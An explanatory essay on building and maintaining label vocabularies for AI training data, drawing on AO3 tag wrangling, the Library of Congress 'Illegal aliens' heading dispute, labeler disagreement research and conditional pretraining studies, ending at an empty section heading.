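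The same conflict could arise over "sycophancy". Users might apply the word to any gushing reply, while researchers use it mainly for abandoning correct answers. AO3 generally follows its users' usage. An AI developer has less reason to do so, because it may also use its labels to train a model. Training on a loose label that is good enough for finding complaints could teach the model to avoid harmless behavior.

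### The cost of a wrong merge

Suppose 600 replies have the label "sycophancy", another 400 have the label "politeness", and someone merges the labels. A search for sycophancy now returns 1,000 replies, but only 600 are relevant. Precision, the share of results that the searcher wanted, has fallen from 1 to 0.6. A search for politeness now has a precision of 0.4. Recall, the share of wanted replies that the search finds, is still 1 for both searches.

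Failing to merge true synonyms has the opposite effect. If 600 replies are tagged "flattery" and 400 of the same kind are tagged "glazing", a search for "flattery" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.6. The F1 score, a common way to combine the two measures, is their harmonic mean. It is 0.75 in both cases, so the two mistakes are equally bad by this measure.

A developer can correct a missed merge at any time by adding a link. A wrong merge is just as easy to correct if the original labels still exist, as they do on AO3. But if the developer has overwritten them, someone has to look at all 1,000 replies again. It is safer to leave labels separate when in doubt, and to always store the original label next to the merged one.

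A metatag often removes the need to choose between merging tags and keeping them separate. AO3 explains that its filters treat merged tags as the same tag, whereas readers can still filter out each subtag individually. A developer could put sycophancy and politeness under a broad label such as "agreeable manner" without losing the distinction between them.

A wrong merge clutters searches, and in training it could also change how a model behaves. If a developer conditions a model on the merged label, 40 percent of the examples it learns to associate with "sycophancy" are merely polite, so steering it away from the label would probably make it ruder as well as less sycophantic. This is an inference from how conditioning works, not a result from an experiment with these labels.

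Price's study gives some idea of how often volunteers make bad merges. In April 2016, Price collected 8,182 tags that appeared alongside one romantic pairing from the *X-Men* comics and compared the authors' wording with the wranglers' versions. Merging synonyms reduced 4,368 distinct tag names to 2,752, a cut of 37 percent. (The 63 percent that Price reports as the share of tags wranglers had processed is the share of names that remained.) The mix of broad tag types hardly changed, so Price judged that the wranglers had mostly preserved the authors' meaning.

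Price found tags that wranglers had "shoehorned" into broader ones. They had made "loroki", a tag for a romance between the characters Loki and Storm, a synonym of "Marvel", and had done the same with the title of a comic series. Both merges break the rule against linking specific tags to general ones. Price considered such cases a minority, though frequent enough to affect some categories. The study covers only one part of one fandom, but it shows that a clear written rule doesn't prevent the error it forbids.

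### Who does the work

The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the nonprofit that runs AO3, publishes monthly figures for tag wrangling. According to OTW (2026), volunteers wrangled over 650,000 tags in May 2026, or about 1,400 each, which implies some 460 wranglers. In February, they wrangled 543,000, or about 1,200 each. The monthly workload had grown by about a fifth in three months, while the number of wranglers had barely changed.

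Volunteers' hours vary widely, but one wrangler told AO3 that she averages at least five hours a week. If that is typical, 1,400 tags a month is roughly one a minute, so most decisions must be quick, and many probably leave the tag alone. In September 2012, fewer than one in ten free-form tags were available in the filters.

The archive has grown much faster than its workforce. In December 2012, close to 160 wranglers looked after more than half a million works. By March 2026, the archive had more than 17 million works, about thirty times as many, and roughly three times as many wranglers. In 2012, the wrangling committee predicted that its work would grow more slowly than the archive because most new stories reuse existing tags. A popular fandom might receive 100 new works in a day but only one new relationship tag.

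Tag counts support this argument. For *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (2023), Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues collected nearly every public work posted on AO3 up to August 2021. AO3 writers had used 9.7 million distinct free-form tags, but the 2,000 most common accounted for 52 percent of all uses. Wranglers had linked about a fifth of the distinct tags, and these covered 77 percent of uses.

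A developer's final vocabulary will be tiny by comparison, but it may be drawn from a large number of raw terms. At 1,400 tags a month, one wrangler would need about six years to review the 100,000 tags that ChatGPT produced for #InsTag. All of AO3's wranglers together could do it in about five days.

AO3's system would also keep working in part if every wrangler quit. As AO3 pointed out, existing links would still work, and new tags would behave like those on Tumblr. But relying on one volunteer-run site carries its own risk. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) describes a security incident that took AO3 offline from October 29 to November 15, 2026.

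### Wrangled tags as training labels

Some AO3 authors warn readers about violence, abuse and other distressing material. Researchers have used these warnings to train classifiers, so the warnings are the closest available parallel to behavioral labels, although they describe stories rather than how an AI system behaves.

Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, started with 571,525 works that their writers had marked with a fixed warning, "Graphic Depictions Of Violence". The team used free-form tags to pick out clear examples. In the smaller of two datasets, violent works qualified if half of their other tags also appeared on other violent works. Works without a warning qualified if their tags rarely appeared on violent works. The classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.798, and a later version of the study, *Trigger Warnings* (2023), reports scores between 0.8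 and 0.9. These scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would handle borderline stories, because the team deliberately favored works that were easy to tell apart when building the 2022 datasets.

Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues attempted a much broader vocabulary. They combined the guidelines of eight universities into 36 warnings, 29 of them narrow, such as "animal abuse", and 7 broad, such as "discrimination". They then used the wranglers' links to match authors' tags to these warnings:

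1. Annotators labeled the 2,000 most common tags by hand.
2. The team found about 5,000 general-concept tags at the top of AO3's trees and decided by hand which of them called for a warning.
3. Every synonym and subtag below inherited the warning.
4. If a subtag didn't fit the inherited warning, the team cut the link and gave the subtag a new label.

In this way, Wiegmann and colleagues classified about two million distinct tags, which writers had used 41 million times. Around 14 percent of the distinct tags were warnings. The inherited labels agreed with hand labels 94 percent of the time on the most common tags and 96 percent on a sample of less common ones. These results are good evidence that careful links between tags can extend a few thousand human judgments to a very large vocabulary. The fourth step was still necessary, because a tree that works well for browsing doesn't always pass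 warnings down correctly.

The method was weaker on rare tags. The team looked at tags in which authors had explicitly written "trigger" or an abbreviation such as "tw". The method assigned one of the 36 warnings to 79 percent of the distinct tags that wranglers had linked, but to only 35 percent of all the distinct tags in this group. The rule of three probably explains much of this gap, since wranglers usually leave rare tags unlinked. Leaving them unlinked is reasonable for a search filter, but for labels of misconduct it carries the same risk as #InsTag's cutoff.

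Predicting the warnings from the stories was much harder than matching the tags. The team trained several classifiers on 1.1 million works. The best had an F1 score of 0.52 on the 36 warnings, counting all decisions together. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall was 0.40, so it missed most of the warnings that authors had given. Scores reached about 0.88 for pornography, the most common warning, but fell to between 0 and 0.2 for the rarest. With only the seven broad categories, the best overall score rose to 0.66.

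Part of the difficulty was technical, since two of the four classifiers could read only the beginning of a long story. The labels writers gave their own stories may also be a problem. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, had trouble predicting age ratings and found some evidence that writers had rated their own works incorrectly. The competition dataset *PAN23 Trigger Detection* treats the writer's decision as correct by definition, but different writers may still apply the same warning differently.

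Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of disagreement in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* by having three people judge whether each of 4,135 five-sentence passages from the archive needed a particular warning. The annotators had a written definition, two examples and weekly meetings to discuss unclear cases, but their average agreement was only 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was lowest for war, at 0.22, and highest for racism, at 0.52.

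At least one annotator wanted a warning on 1,901 of the passages, but all three wanted one on only 353. Some annotators were more sensitive than others. For violence, one marked 9 percent of passages, while the other two each marked 25 percent. Merging synonyms could not fix this disagreement, because all three were already using the same word. A developer that has standardized its label names still has to find out whether labelers agree on which cases each label covers.

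### Automating the links

Programs can already compare the wording of tags, but a wrangler often has to look at how people use them. The evidence suggests that these tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

*FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) collects 90 long AO3 stories, used with their writers' permission. The researchers replaced the writers' tags with canonical forms where these existed and sorted the tags into categories such as plot, theme and style. They then measured how similar the stories' tags were using an embedding model, the kind of tool #InsTag used to find near-synonyms. Together with simple checks for a shared author or fandom, this produced 12 kinds of similarity score.

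To compare stories from different fandoms, the team rewrote nearly half of the tags in general terms. "Protective Cristina Yang", for example, became "protective character". Merging these two tags on AO3 would break its rule against linking the specific to the general. The team kept the original tag in a separate category, which avoided the loss of detail that merging usually causes.

The tag-based scores matched human judgment fairly well. Two annotators decided which of two stories was more like a third, and they agreed 82 percent of the time. When they agreed, the scores matched their choice in 80 percent of cases.

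Johnson and colleagues then gave embedding models the stories without the tags. On theme, no model's ranking of similar stories correlated above about 0.15 with the tag-based ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models were much better at detecting a shared author, with correlations of up to 0.41. They seem to have picked up writing style more readily than subject matter. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

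*FICSIM* tested whether models can compare whole stories, not whether they can tell if two tags mean the same thing. A language model might do the latter well after reading a few examples of each tag in use. AO3 publishes its wranglers' links, so researchers could hide some of them, give a model the guidelines and examples of each tag, and count how often it makes the same choice as the wranglers. They should score synonyms and subtags separately, because a model that merges too freely could get most of the obvious synonyms right while repeatedly making the "Werewolf Dean Winchester" mistake.

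For now, a developer could divide the work as the 2023 trigger-warning study did. People would define the top-level labels and decide doubtful links, and a program would apply those decisions to the many variants. People should also check a sample of the program's merges, with extra attention to rare labels and to pairs where one term is more specific than the other.

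## Settling contested categories

People may object to a vocabulary's categories even when its links are tidy. In a dispute over a name, people agree on which cases belong together but want a different word for them. In a dispute over a boundary, they accept the word but disagree about what it covers. In a dispute over existence, some people think nobody should sort things that way.

Suppose three labelers object to the label "toxic". One prefers the word "uncivil" for the same messages. Another asks whether a slur counts when friends use it affectionately. The third wants to abolish the category because they think threats, insults and swearing don't belong together. A developer can settle the first objection by choosing one word and linking the other to it. The second requires a decision about particular cases, and the third depends on what the category is for. Real arguments often mix all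 three, as a long dispute over a library heading shows.

### The "Illegal aliens" heading

The Library of Congress maintains subject headings that thousands of other libraries use in their catalogs. One of the oldest was "Aliens", for people who are not citizens of the country they live in. The Library added "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993. According to its announcement *Library of Congress to Cancel the Subject Heading “Illegal Aliens”* (2016), the Library took the phrase from published literature and reference works, as it does for all its headings.

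In 2014, students at Dartmouth College came across the heading during research and asked for "undocumented" instead of "illegal". *A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes* (George, Grant and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the students and a Dartmouth librarian submitted five proposals in June and that the Library rejected them in December. The Library preferred legal terms for legal concepts, and authorities such as Black's Law Dictionary used "illegal aliens". It also argued that "undocumented immigrants" meant a different group, since some of the people concerned don't intend to settle and many have documents of some kind.

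The students' supporters then turned to the American Library Association (ALA), whose council voted almost unanimously for "Undocumented immigrants" in January 2016 and called the existing phrase "dehumanizing, offensive, and inflammatory". The Library still disliked the proposed wording, but its legal, research and cataloging staff met in February to look for an alternative.

On March 22, the Library announced that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative and that it would cancel the heading. It would also replace "Aliens" with "Noncitizens", partly because people took the old heading to mean beings from other planets. Some libraries later found that catalogers had used "Aliens" for books about extraterrestrials. Books about people living in a country illegally would get two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", because the staff chose to name the act rather than describe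 the people as illegal or unauthorized. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) reported that about 6,900 catalog records needed revision.

Republicans in Congress tried to stop the change. In April, Representative Diane Black introduced a bill to make the Library keep both old headings. C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* reported that one of the bill's backers, the Federation for American Immigration Reform, called the Library's plan a "blatant capitulation to political correctness". The bill never came to a vote, but the House Appropriations Committee put a similar instruction in its report on the Library's budget, telling the Library to keep, "to the extent practicable", headings that matched the wording of federal immigration law. Loretta Sanchez, a Democratic representative from California, objected in the House that the phrase was dehumanizing and that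 Congress had never interfered in this way before.

The final law left out the committee's instruction. In May 2017, Congress instead directed the Library to publish its process for changing headings and to allow input from stakeholders, including members of Congress. The Library also had to consider statutes, reference works, websites and the titles in its own collection as evidence of common usage. The American Library Association's *Resolution on Replacing the Library of Congress Subject Heading "Illegal Aliens"* (2021) notes that this law did not require the Library to keep the old heading. Even so, the Library paused its plan. It had opened a public survey in May 2016 and promised a decision that year, but after the survey closed in September, it said nothing about its deliberations for more than four and a half years.

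The Library acted on November 12, 2021, almost seven and a half years after the students' request. It chose "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", keeping the word "illegal" but applying it to the act. The ALA welcomed the new terms. Two Republican senators complained that the decision had "everything to do with a progressive preference to control language", according to infoDOCKET's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive Illegal Aliens Subject Headings* (2021). Book Riot's *Library of Congress Subject Heading Change Doesn’t Address the Real Issue* criticized the change as inadequate.

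The dispute was hard to settle partly because the students and the ALA wanted a new name for the category, while the Library objected that the name they proposed didn't cover the right people. The Library's own solution replaced the category with two broader headings for the same books. This probably makes searches less precise, because a book about foreign students and border smuggling could get both headings without being about people who live in a country illegally. In July 2016, an ALA working group had suggested keeping a narrower version of the category, with "Undocumented immigrants" for most of the books and more specific terms for those about people who weren't immigrants.

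### Local fixes and fast decisions

Other libraries could change the heading without waiting for the Library of Congress. Hennepin County Library in Minnesota began using "Undocumented workers" as early as 1981. In 2019, George and colleagues surveyed institutions about their own solutions and received forty responses. Some libraries replaced the old heading, while others added a new one beside it. Adding a heading was quicker and let readers search with either phrase, but it left the offensive wording in the catalog.

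Local control created its own inconsistencies. Most of the libraries that added alternatives chose "Undocumented immigrants", but they had no standard replacement for "Alien detention centers". Suggestions included "Immigrant detention centers" and "Noncitizen detention centers". Changing headings locally also took work. According to Harvard University's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’*, a task force spent more than six months planning the change that Harvard made in January 2021.

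The Library of Congress has since changed other disputed headings much faster. On August 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". On September 3, the Library scheduled a proposal to change the heading. It announced the next day that it would take no comments, and it approved the change on September 11 (Fox, 2026, *Library of Congress*). In 2025, it had allowed 24 hours for comments on changes to the headings for the Gulf of Mexico and Denali, the Alaskan mountain.

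The Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 09 LCSH 2 (September 2026)* (2026) gives a 1947 law on standardizing place names across federal departments as the basis for the Library's decision. Fox, a librarian, disputes that the Library had no choice. Its manual prefers the names approved by the federal naming board but also tells catalogers to consult other authorities, and it already departs from the board by using "Great Britain" instead of "United Kingdom". Two weeks later, Canada's national library created its own heading under the name "Ontario, Lake" and told its staff to stop using the American one, as Librarianship.ca's *Library and Archives Canada adds “Ontario, Lake (N.Y. and Ont.)”* (2026) reported.

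An AI developer could face similar pressure from a government or a large customer over labels such as "misinformation" or "extremist". The Library's experience suggests, by analogy, that the developer should publish a procedure for disputed labels before it needs one. A published procedure doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it helps outsiders notice when the developer skips a step.

### How AO3 handles disputes

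AO3 avoids some disputes by letting writers decline to say whether a warning applies. Every work must carry at least one entry from a short list of archive warnings. Four entries name specific content, including graphic violence and the death of a major character. "No Archive Warnings Apply" means the work contains none of the four. "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" means the writer isn't saying, so any of them could be present. A writer might choose this last option to avoid spoiling the plot, or because it isn't clear whether a fight scene counts as graphic. Readers who don't want to take the risk can filter these works out.

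An AI dataset loses this distinction if labelers can only mark a reply as deceptive or leave it blank. A blank could mean that the labeler judged the reply honest, couldn't decide, or never looked at it. A developer who trains a classifier on these labels would normally treat every blank as an example of honesty. An explicit "not assessed" or "declined to judge" option would separate these cases.

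The committee review for general concepts works differently, because these tags affect every fandom. AO3 says the committee checks that new tags are easy to understand and don't duplicate existing canonical ones. According to AO3 News (2025), straightforward additions had priority over renaming canonical tags or creating new ones on more complex topics. One announced batch included "Claws", "Head Pats" and "Banquets & Feasts", but also "Child Trafficking". AO3 also reminds users that a missing tag hasn't necessarily been rejected, since the committee may not have reached the concept yet or may need to discuss it further.

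Major changes to the wrangling guidelines go through three phases. Committee members first set out the problem, raise concerns and propose solutions. They then choose the solution that works best in the widest range of cases, since no rule suits every fandom. Finally, they draft the wording and examples and ask the whole committee for feedback.

This can take a long time. One user who asked about a planned policy on fandom metatags had been following it for several years. The policy was in its second phase, and the committee gave no completion date. The committee believed that taking time over a guideline reduces unintended consequences and the need to revisit the rule. A wrangler interviewed in August 2025 gave other reasons for slow changes within the committee, including "organisational inertia" and a lack of people.

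Little of the wranglers' work involves new general concepts. Around the time they finished processing May's 650,000 tags, they announced only 23 new general canonical tags, according to AO3 News (2026). Across the four newsletters from April to July, they processed about 2.4 million tags and announced 102 new general canonicals, or one for roughly every 24,000 tags. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because AO3 doesn't announce every change and most incoming tags never raise a question for the committee. Still, it shows that a system can keep up with a large volume of routine decisions while making contested ones slowly.

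AO3 can delay settling a contested tag because writers keep using their own words in the meantime. A developer about to train a model on a label for deception has a deadline, and the difficult label may be the one it needs most. Settling the easy cases first is a sensible way to build a vocabulary, but the developer also needs a temporary rule for the rest.

### Labelers with different boundaries

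Disagreement about AI labels is partly systematic. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that people had labeled for offensive or hateful language. Tweets with features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic, and classifiers trained on the labels picked up the same pattern. They flagged tweets in that dialect, or by people who identified as African American, at up to twice the rate of other tweets. When the researchers told labelers which dialect a tweet was in, they were less likely to call it offensive.

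*Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), also co-written by Sap, linked such ratings to the labelers' own beliefs. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Because they were stricter about one kind of language and more lenient about the other, moving the threshold for "toxic" up or down wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

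More recent findings differ on how much a labeler's background reveals about their judgment. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues had a large and varied group of people judge the safety of images that AI systems generated from 1,000 prompts. Perceptions of harm differed significantly between demographic groups, by an amount that depended on the context. For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how individual people would label text. Adding information about each person's background improved the predictions, but mostly because it let the models identify particular labelers. The models learned little about how background relates to judgment.

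These findings are compatible, since two groups can differ on average even when people within each group differ much more. Developers therefore have good reason to recruit labelers from varied backgrounds, but much less reason to assume that one labeler speaks for a group or to ask a model to imitate a group's judgments instead of recruiting its members.

Using models as labelers doesn't remove the problem of dialect either. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024), Fahim Faisal and colleagues tested three language models on 60 language varieties and found that their toxicity judgments were sensitive to dialect. The models' agreement with human judges was even weaker than their consistency across dialects. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but a developer can easily repeat the test by writing the same message in two dialects and checking whether the label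 changes.

### Keeping a record of disagreement

The usual way to settle disagreement between labelers is a majority vote, but the result depends on who takes part. Suppose 80 percent of one group would call a message toxic, and only 20 percent of another group would. If the first group makes up three-quarters of the labelers, 65 percent of all labelers will call the message toxic, and it will be labeled toxic. If the first group makes up one-quarter, only 35 percent will, and the message will be labeled not toxic.

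A small panel's verdict depends partly on chance. If 60 percent of all labelers would call a message toxic, a random panel of three will reach the opposite verdict about 35 percent of the time. Storing only the winning label makes this close call look the same as a unanimous one.

A developer can instead keep every judgment. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a single model to predict each labeler's verdict separately. It predicted the majority label at least as well as models trained only on that label. The spread of its predictions also matched disagreement among labelers more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty did. This approach still requires several judgments per item and a record of who made them, so it raises costs and may require protecting labelers' privacy.

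A middle category is simpler to store and use. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models that sort user requests and AI replies into "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". The last label covers content that may count as harmful in some contexts or applications but not in others. To find such content, the developers trained stricter and more lenient versions of a classifier by changing the balance of safe and unsafe training examples. They then labeled items "controversial" when the versions classified them differently.

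This is an efficient way to find borderline cases, but it measures disagreement between classifiers, not between people. If both versions learned to treat a dialect as offensive, they would both label a harmless message in that dialect unsafe, and it wouldn't be put in the middle category. The definition also combines cases where harm depends on context with cases where people who know all the facts still disagree. More information about the conversation may settle the first kind, but someone has to choose a policy for the second.

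Developers can also separate describing conduct from judging it. They could ask labelers whether a reply invents a deadline, hides a relevant cost or appeals to the user's fear, rather than whether it is "manipulative". Someone else can then decide which of these are unacceptable, and in what setting. The three annotators who agreed so poorly in the trigger-warning study had to decide whether a passage needed a warning, which combines description and judgment. The results therefore can't show whether they saw different things in the text or had different standards.

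However, a developer can't derive the judgment automatically from the description. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people whether an item had certain factual features, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive. They asked others whether the item broke a rule based on those features, such as an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs. The first group's answers implied more violations than the second group found, and models trained on the factual answers were correspondingly harsher.

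The same thing could happen with "manipulative". Labelers might agree that a reply warning someone about a gas leak appeals to fear, yet not consider it manipulative. The developer should therefore ask labelers about both the facts and the verdict on at least a sample of replies. If they agree about the facts but not the verdict, the guidelines need a policy decision rather than a clearer description.

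### Deciding at the point of use

One objection to a middle category such as "controversial" is that an AI system has to act. A filter must either show a reply or block it, and the label doesn't determine which. Labelers may also use the category to avoid difficult decisions, including ones that clear guidelines would settle.

The developer of a label and the operator of a product don't have to make the same decision. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. A homework helper for children could use the strict mode, while a tool for researchers who study extremism could use the loose one. If the label had only two values, one of these operators would have to accept the other's boundary or relabel the data.

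This works best when a system consults the label each time it acts, since operators can't restore text that a filter removed before pretraining. Some categories also need one rule everywhere. For example, a developer wouldn't want each customer to decide whether instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous or only controversial.

A small company left to define "toxic" for itself may not have anyone who can judge what its users would consider toxic, and it will probably keep whatever setting it receives. The default then settles the dispute for most users, even if the developer describes the category as undecided. Similarly, libraries could change the heading "Illegal aliens" locally, but Sanford Berman, a cataloger who had long campaigned for such changes, complained that too many deferred to the Library of Congress.

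A developer that uses a middle category should therefore choose its default deliberately, explain the reasons and test it on the groups most likely to disagree. It should also record why each item is in the category, with separate codes for missing context, missing policy and disagreement between labelers. More context may resolve the items that lack it, and a new rule may resolve those that no policy covers. Where labelers disagree, the developer may have to accept the disagreement and let the operator choose when that is safe.

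## Using labels to condition a model

An operator who filters replies can decide what to do with a "controversial" one each time the filter runs, but a developer who conditions a model on labels has to decide before training, when the model learns each label's boundary. Experiments on small models show that conditioning works, but the labels in those experiments kept the same meaning throughout. The closest evidence about changing labels comes from image generators whose developers took their labels from a public tagging site.

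### From a score to a label

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Conditional training keeps that task but adds labels to the text:

1. A classifier or a rule scores each passage, for example by estimating how likely it is to be toxic.
2. The developer compares the score with a threshold and puts a label token in front of the passage.
3. The model trains on the labeled text by predicting the next token, so it learns what kind of text usually follows each label.
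4. When the model is in use, the developer starts its output with the wanted label, and the model continues with text of that kind.

Ordinary pretraining teaches the model *p*(*x*), the probability of a passage *x*, while conditional training teaches it *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of that passage given the label *c*. The unwanted text stays in the training data, so the model can learn facts and grammar from an insulting forum post without imitating it later.

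Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared this method with several others. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. For conditional training they used two labels, "good" and "bad", in three separate tasks:

| Task | What scored the text | When a passage counted as "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments | Its estimated probability of being toxic was 0.00056 or less |
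| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub, a program that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | The program found nothing |
| Follow the style guide for Python code | pycodestyle, a program that checks code against the guide | The line broke no rules |

The team labeled individual sentences or lines of code, which worked much better than labeling whole documents. They also left a random 1 percent of sentences unlabeled, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

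Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. It worked better when used from the start of training than when introduced later. On personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for a model trained with them only in the second half and 0.0023 for one trained with them only in the last tenth. Filtering out the worst documents did slightly better than conditional training on code style, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks.

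None of the methods made a model safe against deliberate attack. When another model spent ten rounds writing prompts to provoke unwanted text, the scores of all the models kept rising, with no clear sign of leveling off.

These results show that a model can learn a label's boundary, but the scoring program set that boundary. The toxicity threshold was so strict that only about 5 percent of sentences counted as "good", so most of the "bad" ones were harmless. Scrubadub also looks for names of people, places and organizations, so "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would probably count as "bad". Korbak and colleagues then used the same programs to score the models' output. If Detoxify had scored a dialect as toxic, as Sap and colleagues found with other classifiers, the model would have learned to avoid the dialect and its test score would have improved.

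### Web addresses as labels

A label can record where a document came from instead of describing conduct. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled each document with the address of its source website. The address appeared before the text for the first 90 percent of training, and the model trained on the text alone for the last 10 percent, which the team called the cooldown.

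A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. When the team skipped the cooldown, keeping the addresses until the end of training, and then tested the model without them, the average fell to 50.3. A developer who expects people to use a conditioned model without labels therefore has to include some training without labels.

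The addresses also steered the finished model when added to the prompt. On one test of common sense, the model answered 54.7 percent of questions correctly with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the generated text several times less toxic.

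This steering worked even though the cooldown, the last 16 billion tokens of training, contained no address labels. A developer who tries to retire a behavioral label by leaving it out of new training data may likewise find that the model still responds to it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this with behavioral labels, and their cooldown was not meant to remove the effect.

### A marker for unsafe text

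*Safety Pretraining* used a single warning marker with a much larger model, one of 1.7 billion parameters. To find unsafe text, two classifiers scored each passage from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team kept the higher score because it preferred false alarms to missed cases. It then compared markers amounting to 3, 5 and 10 percent of an unsafe passage's length and found that 5 percent worked best.

The marker was one of several measures. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests as the team added these measures. Each result comes from a test after further training on school mathematics problems, because harmless training like this can weaken a model's safety behavior.

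| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of less safe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why some conduct is harmful | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus the marker and a search that avoids it | 8.4% |

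Together, the marker and the search reduced successful attacks from 20.0 to 8.4 percent. At each step, the search discards the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker, then keeps the most likely of the rest. Because it ranks continuations against one another, it can still keep a harmful one if all the alternatives look worse.

When the team added the marker only after pretraining, about 30 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with about 8 percent when the marker was present from the start. This supports early labeling, but the late-marker model had undergone "standard pretraining". If that means it also wasn't trained on the rewritten texts and refusals, the marker's timing explains only part of the difference.

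*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested timing more directly. The researchers trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety measures at the start, after 20 percent, or after 60 percent of training. Each model saw only safe text until the measures began, and another model saw only safe text throughout.

The best time to start the measures depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20 or 60 percent of training produced the safest models immediately after pretraining, and starting after about 20 percent worked best once the models had trained on mathematics. With the search that avoids the marker, starting at the beginning was best in both tests. But against attacks that add specially optimized text to a request, models that used the search held up better when the measures began after 20 or 60 percent.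 Early marking also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity.

Models that started later also saw fewer marked and rewritten passages, so the study can't completely separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of such text, which suggests that timing matters too. This gives developers who want to steer with labels good reason to use them from the first day of training, but starting then leaves the least time to settle what the labels mean.

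### What drift does to a learned label

Suppose a developer changes a label's definition while collecting data and trains on everything together. Let *p*_old be the distribution of passages with the label under the old definition, and *p*_new the distribution under the new one. If a share *q* of the labeled passages follow the old definition, the model will learn

*p*(*x* | label) = (1 − *q*) *p*_new(*x*) + *q* *p*_old(*x*).

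This follows from the training task. The model predicts the next token best when its predictions match the labeled text, which is a mixture. Nothing in the data indicates that one part is out of date.

For example, suppose a developer has 3 million passages labeled "deceptive" under an old definition that covered only false statements. The developer then widens the definition to include true statements selected to mislead, and labels another 1 million passages. The old share *q* is 3/4, so the model learns 25 percent of the new meaning and 75 percent of the old.

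Suppose also that misleading truths make up 40 percent of the new passages, and that they were just as common in the text behind the old ones. In millions of passages, the data then look like this:

| Type of passage | Old batch | New batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, labeled "deceptive" | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Misleading truth, labeled "deceptive" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Misleading truth, not labeled | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

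Misleading truths make up only 10 percent of the passages labeled "deceptive", but they would make up 40 percent under the new definition. It is arguably more harmful that only 0.4 million of the 2.4 million misleading truths have the label, because the model learns that such a passage is "deceptive" about one time in six. A search that discards the continuations most likely to have the label would remove outright lies first and could easily keep a misleading truth.

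Adding data is a slow remedy. To reduce the old share to 10 percent, the developer would need 27 million new labeled passages alongside the 3 million old ones. It could instead drop the old batch, but it would also have to drop the 2 million unlabeled passages, because the model learns from them that misleading truths are honest. With the many tags that Dearnaley proposed, each label would have its own mixture.

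The formula describes an average, and a real model may depart from it. If the old passages came mostly from forums and the new ones mostly from news articles, the model could learn the old meaning for informal text and the new meaning for formal text. A test on news articles would then make the update look successful. Training order may also matter, because a model could give more weight to the passages it was trained on last.

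The formula applies to boundary drift. Usage drift instead divides the examples between two labels. If labelers switch from "sycophantic" to "glazing" halfway through, the model learns each label from half the examples, and steering it away from one label may not fully suppress the behavior it learned under the other.

Conditioning handles norm drift better than other kinds of drift, provided the labels describe conduct instead of judging it. If a developer used the label "profanity" and later decides that swearing is acceptable in fiction, it can stop steering the model away from that label when the model writes stories. The developer can't do this with a model that learned only "good" and "bad", because the old judgment is part of the label.

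These effects are deductions, because none of the language-model studies described here measured label drift. Each kept its labeling scheme fixed throughout training. A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train small models like those of Korbak and colleagues on labels from two versions of a classifier, mix the versions in known proportions, and check whether the output follows the formula.

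### Image generators and Danbooru's tags

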